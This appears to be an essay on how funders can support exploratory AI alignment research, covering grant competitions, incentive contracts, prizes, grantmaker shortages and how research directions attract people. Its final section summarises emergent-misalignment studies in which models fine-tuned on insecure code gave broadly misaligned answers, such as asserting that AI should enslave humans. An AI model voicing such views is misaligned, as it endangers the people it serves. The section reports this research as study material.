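In alignment, the best-documented recent grant competition is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, shortlisted 101, and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Sixty projects won funding after expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals.

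By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* says that grantees can also get advice from AISI's scientists and computing power, and that AISI planned a second round for the summer.

AISI funded fewer than 8% of applicants, about half the success rate for new R01-type grants at the NIH in 2015. It rejected roughly seven in eight applications at the first stage but funded more than half of the shortlisted proposals, so applicants have most to gain from improving their initial application.

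AISI was open to newcomers from other fields. Its examples include economists from Yale and MIT who will apply the theory of incentives to AI systems, and researchers at Stanford who want to make training outcomes easier to predict. These projects are new to alignment but not necessarily unlikely to succeed.

Feasibility is the criterion most likely to hurt a risky proposal, though the effect depends on how reviewers interpret the word. If they judge whether the team can carry out the project, the alignment researcher's definition of a goal could score well, because she can certainly run her maze test. If they judge whether the project will probably give the hoped-for answer, she will score badly however competent she is. The effect also depends on whether a high innovation score can offset a low feasibility score.

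We can't tell from these figures whether risky proposals fared worse. Suppose 200 of 800 applications were risky. If 15 of them were funded, their funding rate was 7.5%, the same as for the rest. If only five were funded, their rate was 2.5%, against about 9% for the others. The published totals would be the same in both cases. To find out which is true, someone would have to rate every application's chance of success and value without knowing the decisions, then compare funding rates among proposals of similar value. AISI could do this better than Azoulay and Greenblatt because it has the rejected applications.

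### How well experts and models choose

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, and also learned a lot about human judgement. They used an Anthropic model to write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score them. Each proposal went to four researchers, who scored it alone, discussed it in pairs and then scored it again.

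Before discussion, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher agreed only 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't increase agreement. It rose to 68% only for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence afterward.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 clearest pairs, in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was barely better than guessing, and nearly all the other models were indistinguishable from guessing.

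Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, yet both scored near chance here. Fable 5 did better with more reasoning, scoring 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, and that some changed their preferences when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

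The 77% measures agreement among experts, who could all be wrong together. Nobody carried out the proposals, so it doesn't measure how often the experts picked good research. They had about six minutes for each proposal before the discussion, and a commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The proposals were also modelled on four-month experimental projects. Experts would probably find it harder to judge a new definition of a goal, which has fewer precedents.

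Reviewers who often disagree can still judge proposals better than chance. If one proposal in each pair is better and two reviewers make independent mistakes, they will agree 53% of the time when each is right about 62% of the time. A majority of three such reviewers would be right about 68% of the time, and a majority of five about 72%. Adding reviewers therefore improves accuracy slowly, and by less than this if they tend to make the same mistakes.

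For a funder, this suggests using reviewers mainly to remove the clearly bad proposals. Ranking the rest precisely takes a lot of expert time, and another panel might well reverse the order. The funder would do better to fund a varied set of the remaining proposals, perhaps choosing some by lottery, and use early results to decide which ones to continue.

Where trials are easy to run and success is measurable, testing can replace much of reviewers' judgment. Chen and colleagues had AI agents test training methods against known alignment failures. Starting the agents from experienced researchers' ideas didn't improve the results, because the agents could try so many methods that their starting point hardly mattered. Agent foundations has no comparable measure of success, so funders there still depend on expert opinion, even though this is probably the area where it is least reliable.

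The TASTE results are a good reason for funders not to let AI models screen applications yet, even if they receive thousands of AI-written ones. Liu and colleagues describe a further danger, using a mathematical model of authors and reviewers. When work designed to please reviewers is easy to produce, the extra submissions push reviewers towards superficial checks, which make exploratory work even less rewarding. Under some conditions the community gets stuck in this state, even though everyone is responding sensibly to their own incentives. The model is not a forecast about any real funder, but alignment has many applicants with access to good writing software and few qualified reviewers.

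### What an applicant can do

An applicant can reduce the risk a panel has to accept by proposing the work in stages. The alignment researcher might ask for three months of funding to run her maze test and describe the rest of the year as a second stage, which goes ahead only if the definition picks the right agent in at least 15 of 20 pairs. The definition still has only a 5% chance of working. But she can be perhaps 90% sure of finishing the first stage and getting a clear answer, which gives a reviewer who cares about feasibility a reason to approve it.

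She should also try to get the conditions for the second stage in writing, including what would count as a competent failure. The NIH's treatment of approved pivots suggests that a later panel may not give her credit for taking a risk that an earlier panel accepted.

The proposal should say specifically what a failure would teach, because any applicant could write "We will learn a lot either way." She could say, for example, that if the definition can't tell planning agents from agents that repeat a memorised route, then definitions of this type are unlikely to work on larger models, and that she will publish the agents so that others can test rival definitions on them. The funder then gets something useful for its money even if the project fails, which is the most likely outcome.

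An applicant can best answer a sceptical reviewer with a result. If the reviewer gives the definition a 1% chance of being good and it then passes the maze test, Bayes' rule should raise that estimate to about 28% under the assumptions used earlier. The reviewer may still doubt that mazes have much to do with language models, but that is a narrower objection that a later stage could test. The applicant should include the code, the raw results and the date on which she fixed the threshold. Liu and colleagues cite an audit of automated research in which checkers identified problems with about 54% accuracy when they saw only the finished paper, and 82% when they also had the working files.

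Clear writing may help more than applicants expect. When Baig and colleagues analysed why their researchers disagreed, 17% of the causes were misreadings by one of them, 6% were confusing text and 9% were ignorance of relevant earlier work. Applicants can help prevent all of these, which make up nearly a third of the causes. Another 23% were different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Applicants can address some of these by naming the assumption that reviewers are most likely to doubt and explaining which part of the trial would test it.

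Nobody seems to have tested whether these steps raise an applicant's chances of getting alignment funding. AISI could test this in a future round by asking a random half of applicants to include a stopping rule and say what they would learn if the project failed, then comparing reviewers' scores for the two groups.

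## Designing grants and prizes that reward exploration

A funder sympathetic to the alignment researcher's proposal still has to make the work attractive to her, because she would be giving up a year of a decent career in interpretability. The funder can offer her more if her definition of a goal succeeds, or reduce what she loses if it fails.

### Paying for failure or for success

Suppose the safe project gives her a 0.8 chance of a career gain of 1, worth 0.8 on average. The definition gives her a 0.05 chance of a gain of 8, worth 0.4. If she is risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about the average, the funder has to make up the missing 0.4. It could pay her about 0.42 if she fails, since 0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 0.42 ≈ 0.8. Or it could add a prize of 8 if she succeeds, raising her gain to 16, since 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. Both offers cost the funder about 0.4 on average.

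Most people are more cautious than that, because the first gain (a secure job, say) matters more to them than later ones. A common way to represent this is to value each gain at its square root, so a gain of 16 is only four times as good as a gain of 1.

| | Safe project | Definition, with 0.42 for failing | Definition, with a prize of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Value to a cautious researcher | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
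| Gain to someone who doesn't try | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |

The failure payment is slightly too small to persuade the cautious researcher, but raising it to 0.48 would be enough. To persuade her with a prize alone, the funder would have to offer 256, which would cost an extra 12.4 on average, compared with 0.46 for the failure payment.

The last row shows the drawback, which is that someone who takes the money and does nothing also fails and collects 0.42. Even an honest risk-neutral researcher would do better by not trying if she would need more than 0.38 to make up for the effort. The offer will also attract people who have no chance of success and whose other options are worth less than 0.42. A prize attracts neither these people nor those who plan to do nothing. The funder can reduce the problem by paying for something that only real work produces, such as the raw results of the maze test, instead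 of paying for failure itself.

### Manso's contract

In *Motivating Innovation*, the economist Gustavo Manso (2011) worked out how to pay someone to explore when the employer can't see what she does. In his model, an agent works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period she can use a conventional method with a known chance of success, try a new method with an unknown chance, or shirk. The new method looks worse at first, but a single success would make it look better than the conventional one.

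Suppose the conventional method works half the time. The new method seems to have a 40% chance of working, which would rise to 80% after a success. An agent who always uses the conventional method averages one success over the two periods. If the agent instead tries the new method first and goes back to the conventional one only if it fails, the average is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02. Exploring is slightly better overall, although it is worse in the first period.

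If the employer rewards success in the first period, the agent will use the conventional method, which is more likely to succeed then. So the best contract for exploration pays nothing for success in the first period and pays for success in the second. As a result, an agent who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

The contract should sometimes pay for early failure too, depending on which outcome is better evidence that the agent explored. In the example, an explorer is 1.2 times as likely as a conventional worker to fail in the first period (0.6 against 0.5), and 1.28 times as likely to succeed twice (0.32 against 0.25). Two successes are the better evidence, so the employer should reward those. When the new method is much more likely to fail at first, early failure becomes the better evidence, and Manso calls such exploration radical. An agent who fails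 twice may then earn more than one who succeeds and then fails. The contract must still reward two successes, or the agent could collect the failure payment by shirking.

The employer also has to commit in advance to a contract that covers more than one period. With a series of one-period contracts, exploration costs the employer more, and if the new method takes relatively more effort, the employer may be unable to get the agent to try it. A bonus for first-period success leads the agent to use the conventional method, and a bonus for first-period failure leads her to do nothing. The threat of dismissal discourages both shirking and exploring. *Incentives for Innovation* (2008), an earlier summary of the same work on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, lists academic tenure among the arrangements that protect people when they fail.

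Unlike in the model, a research funder can read the researcher's papers to see whether she worked on goals or went back to interpretability, so it doesn't have to infer this from her failures. But it can't easily see how hard she tried. The model also gives every success the same value, which doesn't suit research that is unlikely to succeed.

### The lemonade stand

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested these ideas on 379 people who each ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing a location, recipe, colour and price in each round. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a reasonable strategy for the business district and mentioned that he had never tried anywhere else. The school was the most profitable location, but it needed a very different product, so people who moved there without changing much else did badly at first.

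| How people were paid | Share who found the best location |
|---|---|
| Half of all profits | 40% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half of the profits from the last 10 rounds | 80% |
| The same, but the game ended after round 10 if profits were low | 45% |
| The same, with compensation if the game ended early | 65% |

People on a fixed wage could also explore without penalty, but they did so less systematically. 55% of them kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on the last 10 rounds. The threat of early termination removed most of the benefit of the exploration contract. Ederer and Manso note that this result depends on their choice of profit threshold, which people could reach by staying in the business district.

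The experimenters had also hidden a better location for participants to find, so exploring was the right decision. An unlikely research direction usually has nothing to find, and searching it takes years rather than an hour. Researchers in Shanghai and Singapore registered *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, a repeat of the three main conditions that they planned to finish in April 2026.

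### Howard Hughes investigators

The best evidence from real scientists concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US nonprofit that funds people instead of projects. It appoints investigators for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction whenever they like. The first review is fairly lenient and requires only five papers, although investigators publish 29 on average in that time. Those who lose their appointment get two more years of funding while they look for another source. A standard NIH grant supports a specified project for three to five years, and its renewal review is less lenient.

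Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared the two. Because the institute chooses scientists who are already exceptional, ordinary grant holders would have been a poor comparison group. They used NIH-funded scientists in the same subfields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They estimated each scientist's chance of being appointed from their record, gave more weight to those who most resembled the appointees, and compared how the two groups' work changed over time.

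Appointment increased the number of papers investigators published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. Investigators also had more flops, publishing 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than their least cited paper from before their appointment. Their topics became more novel, and a wider range of journals cited them.

Azoulay and colleagues interpret the increase in flops as a sign of bolder research. But total output grew by about the same proportion, so flops made up roughly the same share of papers as before. The increase in hits is more impressive, because hits grew much faster than output.

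The study can't show that tolerance for failure produced the hits. The institute didn't choose investigators at random, and its selectors may have noticed promise that publication records don't capture. Azoulay and colleagues also list other possible causes: more money, better students, investigators learning from each other, and extra citations because of their new status. Even if the programme caused all of the gains, it combines long appointments, freedom, expert feedback and a gradual end to funding for investigators who aren't renewed, so a funder that copied only one of these might get much less.

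Freedom to redirect money mattered to Mario Capecchi, a geneticist who applied to the NIH in 1980 with three projects. Reviewers liked two and told him to drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent nearly all the money on the third anyway. The project worked, the NIH renewed his grant in 1984, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. He has said that his funding would have ended abruptly without strong data in time.

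### What the funder needs to know

A funder has several other ways to support exploration, and each relies on a different kind of knowledge.

| Instrument | What the funder needs to know | Who mainly pays for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Funding people, not projects | Who has good judgement and will work hard | The funder |
| Partial lottery | Which proposals are clearly not worth funding | The funder |
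| One reviewer's right to force an award | Which reviewers it can trust to decide alone | The funder |
| Call for proposals on a named topic | Which topic is important and neglected | The funder, and researchers who change topic |
| Prize | How to recognise a success | The researcher |

Funding people works best when funders can judge their past work. Many alignment researchers have only a year or two of it, so funders tend to rely on recommendations. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, says in *Grantmaking* that it has limited capacity to evaluate applicants, so it can consider only researchers nominated by established experts. Someone whose idea most experts dislike will struggle to get nominated.

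In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder picks the winners at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one for its Explorer grants since 2013. In a survey of applicants published in 2020, 63% found the lottery acceptable and 25% did not. The British Academy began a trial with its small research grants in 2022, and reported more applications and a more varied group of winners. Neither result shows whether the winners took more risks. A lottery stops a small difference in scores from ruling out an unusual proposal, but it doesn't help if the reviewers have already removed everything unlikely to succeed.

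Lotteries could also save time, since a funder that only wants to screen out bad proposals can ask for two pages instead of twenty. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines a one-year fellowship with 300 applicants who each spend a day on the application. Together they spend more research time applying than the fellowship funds.

The right to force an award is often called a golden ticket. Denmark's Villum Foundation gives one to each reviewer in its Villum Experiment programme, where applications are anonymous. A proposal that three reviewers love and two dislike might fail at a panel that seeks consensus, but here it needs only one of the three to use a ticket on it. The funder accepts that a single reviewer may be badly wrong. Anonymity makes it harder for reviewers to reward friends, but in a field as small as agent foundations, they could probably guess who wrote what.

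A funder can use a call for proposals to tell researchers what it wants. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for technical AI safety research, listed 21 areas and marked the funder's favourites and the topics for which it would set a high standard. This saves applicants a lot of guessing, but a funder can list only topics it has already thought of. It may also need to offer a lot of money before established scientists will change direction, as Myers found in biomedicine.

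Prizes require the least advance knowledge from a funder, who doesn't have to predict who will succeed or how. Joshua Graff Zivin and Elizabeth Lyons tested two prize designs in a field experiment with a large life-sciences company. A contest that gave all the money to the winner produced more novel ideas than one that divided the same sum among the ten best. But the contestants developed their ideas over a short period and didn't have to give up a year's salary to enter. A single prize for a long project mainly suits people who can afford to go unpaid if they lose.

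Some funders combine grants and prizes. Bak-Coleman describes the Laude Institute's Moonshots programme, which gives eight teams $250,000 each and six months to develop their projects, then has them compete for a $10 million round. He compares it to a startup accelerator. The seed money makes failure less damaging for the losing teams. But the contest also gives teams a strong reason to choose projects they can demonstrate within six months. Participants in the lemonade-stand game had a similar incentive when poor early profits could end it.

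### Rewarding distance

A funder that rewards novelty may get research that is too far from existing research to be useful. "A Quest for Knowledge", by Christoph Carnehl and Johannes Schneider, models this problem with questions that lie along a line. The answer to one question helps people guess the answers to others, but the guesses become less reliable with distance. Let q be the distance at which a guess based on a single known answer stops being useful.

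Answering a question at distance d beyond the edge of existing knowledge is worth d − d²/(6q), for distances up to 4q. A very close question adds little, because people could already guess its answer. Answering a more distant one extends knowledge into a new area and also improves guesses about the questions in between. The value peaks at 3q. Beyond that, the middle of the gap is too far from both the new answer and existing knowledge for people to say much about it.

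More distant questions are also harder to answer, so a researcher who bears the cost herself will stop short of 3q, the most valuable distance. A grant that makes research cheaper lets her pursue more distant questions and search more thoroughly. A reward that grows with distance also encourages her to go further, but a large enough reward will take her past 3q.

Carnehl and Schneider show that research too far beyond existing knowledge to be most useful now can still be worthwhile when later researchers fill the gap. For example, a precise definition of a goal might be useless to interpretability researchers this year but still give them something to work towards. Whether they do that work depends on getting funding too, so a funder that pays for a distant project should probably also plan to pay for the work that would connect it to the rest of the field. The model fits alignment imperfectly,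 because alignment researchers can't agree how far apart two questions are and don't always recognise a correct answer.

### Two alignment prizes

Alignment researchers have tried prizes several times. In November 2017, Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano announced the AI Alignment Prize for alignment work published online, open to anyone. They received more than 40 entries, and in January 2018 they paid six winners a total of $15,000, three times what they had promised. In the fourth round, which covered the second half of 2018, they paid $20,000 but received only ten entries, and they then ended the prize.

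The judges rewarded theoretical work, giving the top award in the third round to Vanessa Kosoy for her learning-theoretic agenda and one of the top awards in the fourth to two MIRI researchers for a series on agent foundations. But MIRI was already paying those two to do such work, so the prize gave them recognition and some extra money but probably didn't change what they worked on. Larger payments also didn't prevent the fall in entries, so the size of the prize doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

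The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, ran a more focused contest in early 2022. Entrants had to propose a way of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Wentworth's hypothetical Alice gave up on. ARC then looked for a case in which the proposal would fail. It offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000, and a proposal could win even if ARC found such a case, as long as ARC hadn't already described that case.

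ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and gave another 24 proposals $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000, and the problem remained unsolved. ARC later turned its own theoretical work towards heuristic arguments, which are meant to explain a model's behaviour rigorously without a full proof. It hoped they would help with the same problem.

This design avoided two common difficulties with prizes. ARC could judge entries without knowing what a solution looked like, and more than a quarter of entrants got something for an informative failure. The design required experts who understood the problem well enough to find counterexamples to nearly 200 proposals. An entrant could write a proposal in a few evenings, which made the contest accessible to outsiders, but it did not support anyone who needed a year to develop an idea.

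### One large grant or thousands of small ones

By 2026 alignment funders had far more money. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant almost 600 times as large as ARC's total contest payout. Resolution is a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that combines alignment theory with rigorous experiments and uses AI systems for part of the reasoning. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is its only funder so far. The two organisations confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation.

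The grant is $108 million, plus another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs. Those conditions don't require early scientific success, which is consistent with Manso's advice. Resolution says it will use the money either to make progress or to find obstacles that show why alignment is hard, so it can treat a good negative result as part of its work.

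The same $160 million could pay for 8,000 six-week trials like the alignment researcher's, if each cost $20,000 in salary and computing. Some funders do make small grants. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for training models, and *Funding*, a directory of AI safety funders, lists the Long-Term Future Fund as a source for individuals and small projects. The Alignment Project makes mid-sized grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

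Small grants spread the risk across more people and assumptions. Resolution plans to work on several research areas, but a single organisation hires people who get along and share a view of the problem, so its projects are more likely to fail together. But some research needs a large team and a lot of computing, which 8,000 separate trials couldn't provide. As far as anyone knows, there also aren't 8,000 good untested ideas that need funding. Resolution plans to give a small part of its grant to outside researchers, which could support a few long shots that it wouldn't try itself.

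### Money waiting for grantmakers

Funders say their main shortage is now staff. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, but staff time is still its main reported constraint. 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, says in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that much of the new money could take years to spend for the same reason.

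In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, published in May, Coefficient Giving staff member lukeprog (2026) estimated that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. lukeprog also reported that Coefficient Giving had closed one of its calls for proposals because staff were busy designing new organisations and recruiting founders. The post was a job advertisement, so lukeprog had a reason to stress the shortage of grantmakers.

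Readers were sceptical. The blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why anyone would leave money in an account instead. He pointed out that another funder, SFF, hires temporary grantmakers and moves millions of dollars within a month or two. lukeprog replied that some groups want other funders, some could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar, and others are waiting for someone to evaluate them. Another reader estimated that there was already one grantmaker for every 28 people in the field. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that creating new organisations takes far more time than judging applications.

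If staff time is the real limit, small exploratory grants are likely to suffer most. A grantmaker who works 1,800 hours a year and gives out $30 million has to give out nearly $17,000 an hour. At that rate, she could spend only about 70 minutes on the alignment researcher's $20,000 trial, including all the paperwork, so she could reasonably decide to consider a larger grant instead. Funders could avoid this by giving people outside the organisation a budget for small trials, or by drawing lots among proposals that pass a quick check. Both would lead to some poor grants, but the losses would be small.

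### When the next round doesn't come

People considering a change of direction also need to know whether the money will last. The UK AI Security Institute had announced a second round of the Alignment Project for summer 2026, but it now says in *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely that year, though it expects to run other academic grants.

There may have been good reasons for the change, but it could harm someone who had relied on the announcement. An economist who turned down other projects to prepare an alignment proposal for the summer would have lost several months and had nowhere to send the proposal. She would also have reason to trust the next announcement less. Nobody appears to have measured how many people were in this position or what they did instead.

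Short grants that may not be renewed have a similar effect even when every round takes place. With five years of guaranteed funding, the alignment researcher's definition has about a 15% chance of working. If she is instead funded one year at a time, with a 70% chance of renewal each year, her chance of success falls to about 10%, and she has only a 24% chance of still being funded in the fifth year. A cautious researcher will worry more about losing her income than about the five-point drop in her chance of success, and may never start.

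Flexible terms for funders often make researchers' funding less secure. Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors share the cost of projects, lets donors join or leave at any time and doesn't require them to commit money in advance. This probably attracts donors who would otherwise give nothing, but the platform can't guarantee researchers much funding beyond the current round.

Much of the expected new money also depends on a single industry. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a prediction by Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Anthropic has since gone public. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose most of their value or revenue within two years. One person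 Chen consulted got an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that several large safety funders have much of their wealth in AI. In a crash, a researcher could lose her grant just as AI companies stopped hiring, so she couldn't count on finding an industry job.

A funder that can't promise five years of support could at least promise temporary support after a researcher's funding ends, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does. If six months of support cost $60,000 and there were a 30% chance of needing it, the promise would cost $18,000 on average. Paying the whole grant at the start would also protect the researcher from a crash that left the funder unable to pay, but the funder could no longer stop paying if she did no work. Instead, it could give the full sum to a third party to release in yearly payments on evidence that she did the work, whatever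 the result.

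## Signals that bring researchers to a direction earlier

Even with secure funding, the alignment researcher would be working almost alone, and one person is unlikely to turn a definition of a goal into a research agenda. Others will join her only if they think the idea is worth their time, and few will study it closely before deciding. Most will go by the latest experimental result or by who else is working on it.

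### When everyone hears the same bad news

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman imagines four medical researchers who can each work on an old treatment or a new one. They already know how well the old one works. Their estimates of the chance that the new one is better are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they favour, so only the last two test the new one.

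Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests go slightly against it, each giving a result that is one and a half times as likely if the treatment is worse. When all four researchers hear both results, Bayes' rule lowers their estimates to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Now nobody favours the new treatment, so nobody tests it again. Working on the old one teaches them nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such misleading results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had heard only her own result, her estimate would have fallen to about 56%, and she would have run another test.

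Zollman then simulated groups of researchers who start with random beliefs, test the option they prefer, and update on their own results and those of connected colleagues. He compared rings, in which each researcher hears from two neighbours, with networks in which everyone hears from everyone. Researchers in rings found the better option more often but took much longer. Among all possible networks of up to six people, those with fewer connections were generally slower but more reliable.

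The effect is fragile. In Zollman's simulations, the better option worked 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2016) reran the model with other values. With six researchers, the ring's advantage shrank to about two percentage points when the better option worked 51% of the time, and nearly disappeared at 53%. It also shrank when researchers collected more data in each round. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that fields shouldn't cut communication based on this model, because they rarely know whether their problem is hard enough for less communication to help. Zollman agrees in a later survey of such models (*Beliefs and Social Networks*, 2025) that variety matters mainly for difficult problems. He cites laboratory experiments in which groups sometimes did better with less information, but notes that many of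 the models' large-scale predictions remain untested.

Agent foundations may well be in the range where the effect holds, since few people work on a hard problem with little data. Secrecy would still be a poor remedy, because MIRI's unpublished programme left outsiders with almost nothing to learn from. A funder could get much of the same protection by paying the most optimistic researcher to run one more test after everyone has heard the bad news. In Zollman's example, that test has a 60% chance of going well if the new treatment is better, and a good result would bring her confidence in the treatment back up from 46% to 56%.

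### Copying whoever seems to be winning

Researchers also copy each other's ideas, usually from people whose work seems to be going well. To find out whether this helps, Louis and Dubova (2026) simulated communities of 20 to 200 scientists in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*. Each simulated scientist runs experiments in an artificial world, where patches of regular structure lie in random noise, and fits a small neural network to the results as its theory. The scientists also exchange data and copy parts of each other's theories. *Success bias* is how strongly they prefer to copy the theories that seem to perform best.

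These simulated scientists can judge a theory only by how well it fits the data they already have. Louis and Dubova also compared the theories with the artificial world itself to measure how much the scientists overrated them. Across 2,301 simulations with randomly chosen settings, the scientists overrated their theories even when they never copied anyone, and the overrating was greater in more complex worlds.

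Stronger success bias made theories look better but had almost no effect on their average actual quality (a correlation of −0.05). It improved the worst quarter of theories (0.36) and damaged the best quarter (−0.57). Scientists with poor theories dropped them for better ones, but this left the community with less variety to draw on in finding even better theories. When Louis and Dubova let an algorithm choose the settings that maximized apparent success, it chose strong copying and very flexible theories. The resulting communities ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success and the 32nd for actual success.

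Whether this trade is bad for alignment depends on what the field needs. If one excellent method would be enough and every developer could adopt it, the quality of the best idea matters most, and copying is harmful. But if a single careless developer could cause a disaster, improving the worst practice is also valuable. So success bias probably does more harm among people looking for new methods than among people applying existing ones.

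Everyone in a simulated community copies in the same way and holds one theory at a time, whereas a real researcher can work on a popular method while also pursuing a private idea. Louis and Dubova accept that their results may not apply much to real science, where nobody knows the structure of the world or how well scientists' theories can represent it. Real scientists can also test a theory on data they set aside earlier, which should reduce the overrating.

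### How alignment itself attracted people

Alignment was once neglected too. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the institute that is now MIRI, and through most of the 2000s only a handful of people worked on the problem full-time. The 2025 count found 620 people in the field. If the field had grown at its recent rate of 21% a year since 2015, it would have had about 90 people then.

The first signals were essays and books. Yudkowsky's online essays gained a readership in the late 2000s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* reached a far larger one. Elon Musk recommended the book that summer, and in January 2015 he pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology. By July the institute had awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, many of them at universities. The book seems to have helped bring in the money,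 though Musk may have had other reasons to give. People had already been making the basic argument for over ten years, but very few researchers had taken up the problem without money or obvious progress in AI.

At the end of 2014, MIRI published a technical agenda that covered decision theory and how an agent should reason about mathematical facts it hasn't worked out yet. In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which instead described five problems in the vocabulary of machine learning and suggested experiments for each. The paper used the example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to clean faster, or cover a mess to avoid seeing it. The next year, a team at DeepMind released small grid worlds in which anyone could test agents for several of these problems.

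Both lists appeared after Bostrom's book, and both had funders interested in the subject. Work on the problems in the 2016 list grew into much of today's field, while agent foundations stayed tiny. A student who knew machine learning could start on the 2016 list within weeks, which probably explains part of the difference. But its authors also worked at places like Google and OpenAI, and many more people knew machine learning than mathematical logic, so the comparison can't show how much the way they wrote the list mattered.

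Visible progress in AI probably had the largest effect in recent years. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers at five large AI conferences. Fewer than 340 a year had a keyword containing "language model" until 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. There were 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Papers on mechanistic interpretability rose from 13 to 100 between 2023 and 2025. Better models made the risk easier to believe in, gave researchers something to experiment on, and made funders richer. Someone with a neglected idea can't arrange any of this, but she can write a list of problems that people with common skills can start on.

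### Emergent misalignment

A result from February 2025 attracted other alignment researchers within months. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for instance by asserting that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a harmless reason, such as teaching.

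In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Betley attributes the discovery largely to luck. In October 2024 his team had submitted a paper on whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. They could have published it soon afterwards but decided to add experiments, and Betley went back to one from a backlog of failures. While trying out the trained model, he asked how aligned it was with human values, though he doesn't know why. It rated itself much lower than the original model had. His colleague Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested checking whether it really was misaligned. It refused a dangerous request, but when they asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it eventually gave a clearly misaligned answer.

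The researchers could easily have missed the effect. The final wording of that question produces a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one. The effect is also very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000.

Others could repeat the work cheaply because the team released its data and code, and the effect also appears in models that anyone can download. By June 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues had produced it in models with as few as half a billion parameters, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports. The same month, researchers at OpenAI linked it to a feature inside the model that resembled a toxic persona. These first substantial follow-ups took about four months. Work was still continuing in June 2026, when *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*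 (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model's internal activity before the narrow training can help predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards.

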